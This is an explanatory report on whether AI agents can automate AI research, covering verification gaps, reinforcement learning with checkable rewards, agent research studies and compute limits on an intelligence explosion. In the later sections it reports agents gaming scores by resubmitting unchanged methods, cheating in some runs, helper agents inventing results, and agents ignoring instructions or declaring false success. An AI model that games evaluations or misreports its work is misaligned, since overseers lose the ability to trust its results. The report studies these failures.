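Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 answers right. When it checks them, it accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. It keeps 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so the share of right answers rises from 40 per cent to about 67 per cent, a gap of about 27 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero.

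Developers can then train the model on the answers it kept. The model improves by at least the gap minus whatever training fails to pass on, so a model with no gap gains nothing from this kind of self-training.

Song and colleagues measured the gap by sampling 128 answers to each question. On trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including the 72-billion-parameter model, which answered 41 per cent correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise the correct answer either. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking is much easier than solving, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8 per cent and had a gap of 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model had no gap, apparently because it couldn't reliably check a finished grid.

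The gains didn't last. When the group repeated the cycle on school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for small and large models. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, perhaps because they had rejected unusual answers that were correct.

Larger models had larger gaps relative to their remaining room for improvement, which is encouraging for the loop. But when Song and colleagues kept the checking model fixed and used stronger models to write the answers, the gap shrank because the remaining mistakes were harder to spot. A research system that gets better at generating ideas would therefore also have to get better at checking them, or use a check that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

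### How much a verdict can teach

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses that kind of check. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then makes the attempts that scored above average more likely and the others less likely.

Take a problem that the model solves in 10 per cent of attempts. If p is the success rate, the information in one verdict is:

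h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p at 0.1, this comes to 0.33 + 0.14, or about 0.47 bits. The table also shows how often a batch of eight attempts would contain at least one success:

| Success rate | Bits in one verdict | Chance of a success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 50% | 1 | Over 99% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

A fully predictable verdict on an attempt carries no information, and it doesn't change the model either. The training rule weights each attempt by its score minus the average score. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the average is 0.1, so the successful attempt gets a weight of 0.9 and each failure gets −0.1. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the model doesn't change, so adding more problems that it never solves doesn't help.

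A full written solution contains far more than one bit of information, but Li and colleagues point out that much of it is irrelevant. If a thousand different proofs would be acceptable, and a model learns to copy one of them, about ten bits of what it learns only identify which proof to write and don't make it any better at mathematics.

### Self-play with fixed rules

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned to play far better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search looked ahead from each position. The rules of the game determined the winner. The network then learned to predict the moves the search favored and the result of the game.

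Self-play keeps the difficulty right because the opponent is always about as good as the player. Each side wins about half of the games that aren't drawn, and a result is most informative when both sides are equally likely to win. The rules are also complete and never change, so AlphaZero could play millions of games without a person checking any of them. The information in its final network came from computing what the rules implied.

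Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, brought this approach to language models. A single model invents programming problems and then solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. In its role as problem-setter, the model earns:

reward = 1 − (the solver's success rate)

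The reward is zero, however, if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The formula gives the highest rewards for problems that the solver rarely gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say it favours problems of moderate difficulty. A 10 per cent success rate gives a reward of 0.9 and a 50 per cent rate gives 0.5, even though the verdicts at 50 per cent carry more information.

After training, the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters scored an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points higher across coding and mathematics tests. Two 7-billion-parameter models improved by 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, even though this training used only code. Overall, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-written problems.

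"Absolute zero" describes only this last stage of training. The models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code, and people wrote the interpreter. The gains may come largely from the models making better use of what they had already learned.

Chen and colleagues describe two successors. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems at the edge of what a second copy can solve. Agent0 extends the approach to tasks that require tools. These systems tend to collapse unless developers control both which problems enter the training set and what ties the reward to reality. Problem-setters can also settle on a narrow type of problem that earns reward, which leaves the solver with little left to learn. Even a good verifier doesn't guarantee stability. In one set of coding experiments in the survey, success rates rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the reward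 was checkable.

### New abilities or better aim?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. They compared models before and after training using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

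An imaginary test with two problems shows how both results can be true. Before training, a model solves the first problem in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 1 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and cuts the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent. With 256 attempts, the original model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

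The original models don't seem to have succeeded through lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in one set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems the original model had solved. They also found that a model could gain new kinds of reasoning by learning from a stronger model.

Later work supports parts of this view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites an experiment that matched RLVR's results without training, by sampling more cleverly from the original model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RLVR raised the single-attempt success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 2.1 points, while its success rate over 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

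Other researchers think Yue's group studied training that was too short or too narrow. *ProRL* (2025) used longer training on more varied tasks and reported new abilities on puzzles where the original model had done badly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested for new abilities on a family of synthetic programming puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved none of them in 128 attempts at each. After training in stages, it solved all of the held-out puzzles.

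That result is consistent with the arithmetic of verdicts, because training in stages can give the model something it sometimes gets right before it attempts the full task. A model with a recorded success rate of zero may also have a small chance of success. If it succeeds 1 per cent of the time, it will fail eight times in a row 92 per cent of the time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that training only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight increased the number it could solve in 256 attempts. Continued training on problems it already solved often reduced that number. The loss of range that Yue's group saw may therefore come partly from training on easy problems for too long.

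The order of training also matters. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning straight after pretraining improved models' results with both 1 and 32 attempts per question. When models had first studied written solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning made them more reliable but did not widen the range of questions they could solve.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The researchers used an artificial language in which they could inspect every step. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned the basic operations and some weak links between them. Reinforcement learning joined these into complete, reliable procedures. On this account, the procedures are new, but the model still needs the right operations and links from earlier training.

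Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the original model would fail no matter how many attempts it had. Language models give almost every text some tiny probability, so hardly anything could meet that standard. In AI research, the number of attempts matters because each one may require a training run. An agent that finds a useful idea once in 10,000 attempts is of little use. Training that raised the rate to one in ten would make it far more useful, even if the ability didn't count as new under this definition.

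Losing rare answers could do more harm in research than in mathematics tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that training tends to eliminate correct answers when a wrong answer is more common. Unusual but correct research ideas face the same risk. Laboratories could keep older models or protect rare answers during training, but they would have to know which rare answers to protect.

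### Which parts of AI research can a program check?

Chen and colleagues rank verifiers from most to least reliable: proof checkers, then tests and other programs that run the work, then models trained to judge, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. They noticed across papers that self-improvement works best where the verifier is strongest, but this is not a measured law. In a census of 45 self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 31 relied on targets a machine could check and 14 on more open-ended targets.

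AI research includes work at almost every level of that ranking:

| Task | Available check | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Making code faster | A timer, plus tests that the output is still correct | Tests can miss errors |
| Improving a training method | The loss of a small trained model | The gain may vanish in a larger model |
| Improving a model's skills | Benchmark scores | The model may learn quirks of the test |
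| Explaining a result | Further experiments and expert judgement | A wrong explanation can fit the data |
| Choosing what to study | Expert judgement and later success | The verdict may take years |

The first two tasks suit automation best, which helps to explain why AI agents have made most of their gains there.

Model judges can cover the other tasks, but they may learn to reward the wrong features. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions, but all the correct examples happened to come from Google's Gemini, which writes at length, and all the incorrect ones from a terser model. The judge learned to reward length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like careful mathematics, so only a test on balanced examples revealed the fault.

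Judging a research plan is harder still. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals, drawn from submissions to a machine-learning conference and labelled with reviewers' soundness scores. All twelve leading models tested rated the proposals too highly. Better judges might fix that, but no verifier can show that a better question is missing from the list of proposals, so for now people have to decide what is worth asking. Relying on people wouldn't by itself prevent self-sustaining acceleration, as long as a fixed number of them could keep choosing well while the research sped up.

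## Can AI systems plan, run and judge their own research?

Suppose a team chooses to study whether a model loses old skills because it trains on new material too quickly. The team designs a test, such as training several small models at different speeds, then runs it, interprets the result and decides what to try next. AI agents can now run most experiments of this kind. They are less reliable at designing good tests and recognising what a failed test means, and hardly anyone has tested whether they can choose a question worth asking.

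### How much research companies hand over

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype of its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, which is full automation. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5 it would identify the problem on its own, then develop, test and deploy a solution.

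Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area had reached AL5.

Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to rate the work. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that AI may be a poor judge of AI-generated work and that the industry has no standard method. The low figure for February suggests that the models don't rate Claude as leading all the work it contributes to. Outsiders can't yet check the ratings, but Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data.

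Such checks can matter a lot. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey on the use of AI models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

The index also provides little evidence about who chooses the questions. Whoever writes a high-level prompt has already decided what to work on, so Claude could lead most of the work while people still chose every question.

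Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern (*Research acceleration*, 2026). It defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by people in the research organisation.

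The agents still needed help. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The tasks in OpenAI's definition can be several times longer. But an intervention might be one short correction, so the figure doesn't measure how much of the work people did.

Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning. That alone is weak evidence, since deciding what to study may take only a sentence, but OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes to build an automated researcher by March 2028 that would set its own questions and need less supervision.

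Anthropic has evidence that Claude can handle loosely specified problems. In May 2026, another copy of Claude judged that it had succeeded in 76 per cent of the most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours. Nobody told it how to do this, but an end to the crashes would be a clear sign of success, which research questions often lack.

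### Two unpublished papers

Ordinary peer review is unreliable for judging AI-written research. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave agents questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and asked the original authors to grade the results. Because the submissions were unpublished, the agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had already spent months on the same questions.

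One question was about the personas language models take on and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, with $3,000 to spend on its own usage, additional credit for experiments, and full access to the web.

The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the tables paper a 1.

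The agents did all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

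Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The agents then tested these hypotheses on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-picked, and dropped the ones that failed. But small tests often miss real effects. If a test has a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that drops every idea after one failure will discard about seven in ten of its good ideas.

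The agent working on tables dismissed six approaches in its first 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

Each agent could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one. Many of its criticisms matched those of the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over with a different approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

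Dishonesty doesn't explain the failures. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper more attractive. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them. Helper agents did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent caught the problem each time.

This is a very small study, with two papers and five runs, two of which were pilots. The graders were co-authors of the study and knew that AI had written the papers. The paper discloses that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The original authors also had far more time than the agents. A repeat of the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software ran into nearly all the same problems, so the first set-up probably did not cause them. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5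 and GPT-6 Astra might do better.

An earlier study, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), found similar weaknesses. It describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper using six agents, each handling part of the process. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science, an experimental venue that required first authors to be AI systems. The agents showed poor taste in designing experiments and sometimes declared success despite obvious failures.

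The later agents had overcome most of the practical problems, but they still designed weak experiments. They were more likely to give up too early than to claim a false success. Because the two studies used different questions and software, comparing them gives only a rough idea of how much agents improved.

### Choosing the next step

The agents in the unpublished-paper study went wrong largely in how they responded to setbacks. Anthropic has tested that kind of decision separately, using records of its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a direction that led the session off course before it recovered. For each, it showed a model only the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's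 actual step.

Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025.

Since Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement, the result doesn't mean that Claude usually makes better decisions than the staff. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. To see what this implies, suppose that both rates held throughout a project, and let q be the share of the researcher's decisions that were detours. The model's overall rate would be:

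0.64 × q + 0.20 × (1 − q)

This reaches 50 per cent when q is about 0.68, so the model would come out ahead overall only if the researcher took a detour more than about two-thirds of the time.

The comparison is also one-sided, because the judge knew where the researcher's step had led, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. Given the 20 per cent figure, the judge seems not to have simply favoured Claude. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than either score, although with 129 moments each score has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

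### Ten faults with measurable targets

Agents do much better when people have already defined a score for the problem. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten known faults in language models, including deception, telling users what they want to hear, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past safety training.

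For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five tests of the fault. The agents could see one another's methods and scores, so they could build on what had worked.

The agents reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times the size of the originals.

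The choice of score contributed to this result. For each test, the group measured the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that a method had closed. It then combined these fractions using a geometric mean, which multiplies n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closes half the gap on each of three tests scores 0.5. One that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 0.6. An agent therefore couldn't score well by doing well on only the easy tests. When agents optimised for a single test, their improvements didn't generalise.

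The group also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. However, the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, whereas the winning agent method was the best of about 150.

Some of that lead is luck. If 150 methods were equally good, and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues found cheating of various kinds in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 agent runs and excluded those runs.

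Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. For problems like these, they may not need people to suggest methods. They did need people to choose the faults and the tests, and this is the main difference from the study of unpublished papers:

| Stage | Unpublished papers | Ten faults |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The original authors | The people running the study |
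| Designing a test | Agents | Agents designed methods; people chose the tests |
| Running it | Agents | Agents, with a separate scoring program |
| Interpreting the result | Agents | Mostly the scores |
| Deciding what comes next | Agents | Agents, using a ranking of all methods |

An agent working on one of the ten faults could drop a method because other methods ranked above it, but an agent working on an unpublished paper had to decide for itself whether a test had failed because the idea was bad or because the test was flawed.

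Anthropic reports a similar success with agents researching how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The research aimed to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week, while agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

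### Why judgement is the weak link

Research judgement, or taste, is the ability to choose problems that matter, distrust a suspicious result and abandon a dead end. Anthropic thinks people are still better at this than AI systems, and says it is unclear whether today's training methods and architectures could produce it. The company considers it possible but unlikely that more compute and data won't be enough, and that progress will stall until someone finds a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer. It suggests that models may learn taste as they learned to explain jokes, which they once did badly.

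The failures with the unpublished papers don't settle the matter, because some of them look fixable with present methods. Pilot runs without extended reasoning produced papers too poor to send to the graders, so more reasoning clearly helped. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that agents manage time badly because they learned from people, who can't reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. Better training might correct that without a new architecture.

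Training AI systems to judge research would require a reliable way to score their judgement. This study doesn't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper. They and human experts rejected the same two drafts, but both were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done the same.

An agent can raise a flawed score without making progress. If a laboratory rewards agents whenever an AI reviewer accepts their papers, the agents may learn to do better research, but they will also learn whatever else gets papers accepted, such as adding long lists of extra experiments. More capable agents will find more of these shortcuts. Their mistakes will also be harder to spot, as Song and colleagues found when they tested a fixed checking model.

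*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies this worry to research on making AI systems safe. Even if no agent tries to sabotage the work, the results could look convincing while containing critical errors that both people and agents miss. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding. It is strongest where nobody can test a conclusion directly, and weaker where a faulty training method would produce a noticeably worse model.

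People could go on making the important judgements, but their time would then limit the pace. Suppose those judgements take up 5 per cent of the time in a project, and agents do everything else s times faster than before. The whole project speeds up by:

1 / (0.05 + 0.95/s)

If agents do 95% of a project's work 10 times faster, the whole project goes 6.9 times faster. Even if the agents took no time, it would go only 20 times faster. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

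Anthropic argues that research would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good taste. That is plausible while agents are still taking over the other 95 per cent of the work. After that, research could accelerate further only if people judged faster or made fewer judgements for the same amount of progress.

### Who learns from the experiments?

An agent can run a hundred experiments without getting better at research. In the study of ten faults, the agent began every round in a fresh session and relied on a memory file that recorded what it had tried and how each method scored. Training changed the weights of the small models but not those of the agents, so Opus 4.8 was the same model at the end of the work as at the start.

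Written notes don't reliably make up for this. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI test in which models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played a complex board game. The models kept notes on what they learned but played no better after 30 attempts. The agents working on the unpublished papers even lost track of their instructions. At first they acknowledged the rules about how long to spend exploring, but later they ignored them.

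Lasting improvement therefore still depends on retraining, which companies carry out. People make the main decisions. OpenAI says its staff judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

AI systems now do some of the training work. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more advanced model. Using only about 2,400 training examples, it brought the model close to the released version's scores on the ten faults. People set the targets, however, and the experiment didn't test whether the retrained model had become a better researcher.

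METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's response to METR's November report. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, but that development could accelerate further. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

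## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the loop?

An AI system that designed and interpreted its own experiments would still need chips to run them. How much a laboratory could speed up without more chips depends on how well extra thinking can replace the experiments it can't run.

### Where research compute goes

OpenAI isn't unusual in using most of its research compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare three companies:

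| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The OpenAI figure comes from documents for investors, which included projections for the last months of 2024. They list training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The assumption makes little difference: one year would give a share of about 12 per cent, and three years about 8.

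Some of the remaining money paid for synthetic data and for models that the companies never released, rather than for experiments. Experiments also leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

Less is known about Anthropic, because its IPO filing doesn't separate experiments from final training runs. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that training, research and internal use took at least 66 per cent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026.

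These shares show that companies find experiments worth paying for, but not what would happen if a company had far more researchers and the same chips.

### The production function

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experimental compute, and L is research labour, whether human or AI. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ sets how well compute and labour can replace each other. If ρ is above zero, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If ρ is below zero, they are complements, and each is of limited use without the other.

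Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1, and ρ is −0.2. A hundredfold increase in labour shrinks the labour term L^ρ from 1 to 100^(−0.2), or about 0.40. The pace is then (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.40)^(−5), or about 6 times its starting level. As labour grows without limit, the labour term approaches zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), so AI researchers could not raise the pace more than 32 times, however many there were or however fast they thought.

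The table gives the pace for other values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed compute:

| ρ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 1.37 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The last row is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting for experiments.

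When labour doubles, the four rows differ by about 6 per cent, which would be very hard to detect in real data. With unlimited labour, the results range from a doubling to no limit. Ordinary industries rarely see labour grow a hundredfold while equipment stays the same, so their history provides little evidence about the right-hand side of the table.

The equal weights are an assumption too. If compute had a weight of two-thirds, the limit at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 32 to about 7.6.

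A ceiling on the pace also weakens the feedback that self-sustaining acceleration depends on. With equal weights, a one per cent rise in labour initially speeds up research by 0.5 per cent. After labour has grown a hundredfold, the same rise speeds it up by 0.28 per cent if ρ is −0.2, and by only 0.09 per cent if ρ is −0.5. The loop can therefore start above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration and later fall below it.

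### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off in AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The reported elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ) and measures how strongly companies respond to prices. If wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ per cent more compute per researcher. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

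Their model of progress shows how much depends on σ:

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, θ is a constant, and F is the combined input of labour and compute from the production function. The exponent φ reflects whether past progress makes the next discovery easier or harder, and λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel. One assumption of the model is that AI can replace human researchers completely. If efficiency doubles, the same inference chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so progress increases the labour input.

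Suppose, for illustration, that φ is 0.4 and λ is 0.8. If labour and compute are substitutes, the total is φ + λ, or 1.2, and progress explodes because the total exceeds one. If σ is exactly one and the weights are equal, only half of λ counts, and the total is 0.8. If labour and compute are complements, the total falls towards φ alone, which is 0.4. An explosion would then require φ to be above one, in which case a fixed team of human researchers could already cause it. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

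Measuring compute in operations gave an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which suggested that compute and labour were strong substitutes. Measuring it instead by the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, meaning trial runs as large as its main training runs, gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

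The reversal comes from changes in prices. The cost of a computing operation fell sharply while wages rose, and companies bought far more compute per researcher, as they would if compute and researchers were substitutes. But training runs grew so quickly that a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, even though each operation was cheaper.

A hypothetical example shows how the same history can produce both results. Suppose wages double, the price of an operation falls to a tenth, and a company uses 100 times as much compute per researcher. Labour has become 20 times as expensive relative to compute, and the company has shifted heavily towards compute, so σ is about 1.5. Now suppose the frontier run also grew 100-fold. Each frontier-sized experiment costs ten times as much as before, while wages have only doubled, but the company still runs the same number per researcher. It didn't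 replace experiments with people when experiments became more expensive relative to labour, so σ is zero.

Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had a ratio of research to training compute for only one company in one year (one to three, at OpenAI in 2024), and they applied it to every company and every year. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be off, and the frontier estimate could be badly wrong because assuming a constant ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments fixed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research.

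The result for raw compute depends on how compute is priced. A different pricing method lowers σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements but not clearly different from one. In the frontier version, σ stays near or below zero in every check except one, where it is 0.13. Which version is right depends on whether research needs frontier-sized experiments, and a study of four companies can't settle that.

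### Can researchers get more from each chip?

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't hold back an acceleration until its late stages. He was answering critics who took their value of ρ from other industries. One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and a maximum speed-up of about six times. Estimates of ρ across the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15.

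Davidson doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. Most come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher were as good as a company's best instead of its median, and their median answer was six times.

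His main reply is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it pays for them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. Better researchers can also:

- test ideas on smaller models and extrapolate the results
- stop unpromising runs early
- design each run to answer more questions
- work on things that need few large experiments, such as the software around a model.

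Most of these have no equivalent in a washing-machine factory, which is a reason to expect a weaker bottleneck in AI than in manufacturing. Davidson adds that production methods change to suit whatever is plentiful. A laboratory given millions of AI researchers might speed up only a little at first, then much more once it had reorganised its work around them.

He finds a maximum speed-up below ten implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. This is his judgement, based on conversations with researchers and on listing what abundant labour could do. The range is wide, since the maximum speed-up is 32 if ρ is −0.2 and 1,024 if it is −0.1. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will grow 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

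### Improvements that need large tests

Some improvements, such as the Chinchilla rule, barely show in small trials. If the important discoveries are like this, a laboratory needs experiments close to the size of its largest runs, and better algorithms don't let it run more of them. Doubling the algorithms' efficiency makes each trial twice as effective, but it does the same for the main run, so a trial still takes the same share of the chips.

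Suppose a laboratory's experimental chips could do ten full-sized runs a year, or 1,000 runs at 1 per cent of full size, or 10,000 at 0.1 per cent. If the smallest runs predict the full-sized result well, the laboratory gains a factor of 1,000 in the number of useful experiments it can do. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and point out that it doesn't change the conditions for an explosion as long as it stays fixed. A single improvement in extrapolation raises the limit set by computing power but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep learning to predict large runs from ever smaller ones.

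Davidson replies, much as he did to Josephson, that progress hasn't slowed as large experiments have become scarcer. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell.

This is a good reply to the claim that every discovery needs a frontier-sized test, but a weaker one to the claim that some do. Gundlach and colleagues attributed much of the measured progress to the transformer's growing advantage at larger scales. That part could continue for years without new near-frontier experiments, but it would end if training compute stopped growing. As Josephson pointed out, the absolute size of the experiments researchers could run also grew enormously over the decade. It would not grow in a loop with fixed chips.

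### The time a training run takes

Even a company with plenty of chips has to wait for a training run to finish. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took between 90 and 165 days in 2024. If each run took 120 days, a laboratory that needed the result of one before starting the next could complete only three a year, however quickly its AI researchers analysed the results.

More chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because each training step depends on the one before. Better algorithms can shorten it too. If every generation halved the time, the runs would take 120, 60, 30, 15 days and so on, and the whole endless series would fit into 240 days. But a laboratory can use a gain in efficiency either to finish sooner or to train a better model in the same time. If it always chooses the better model, each generation still takes 120 days.

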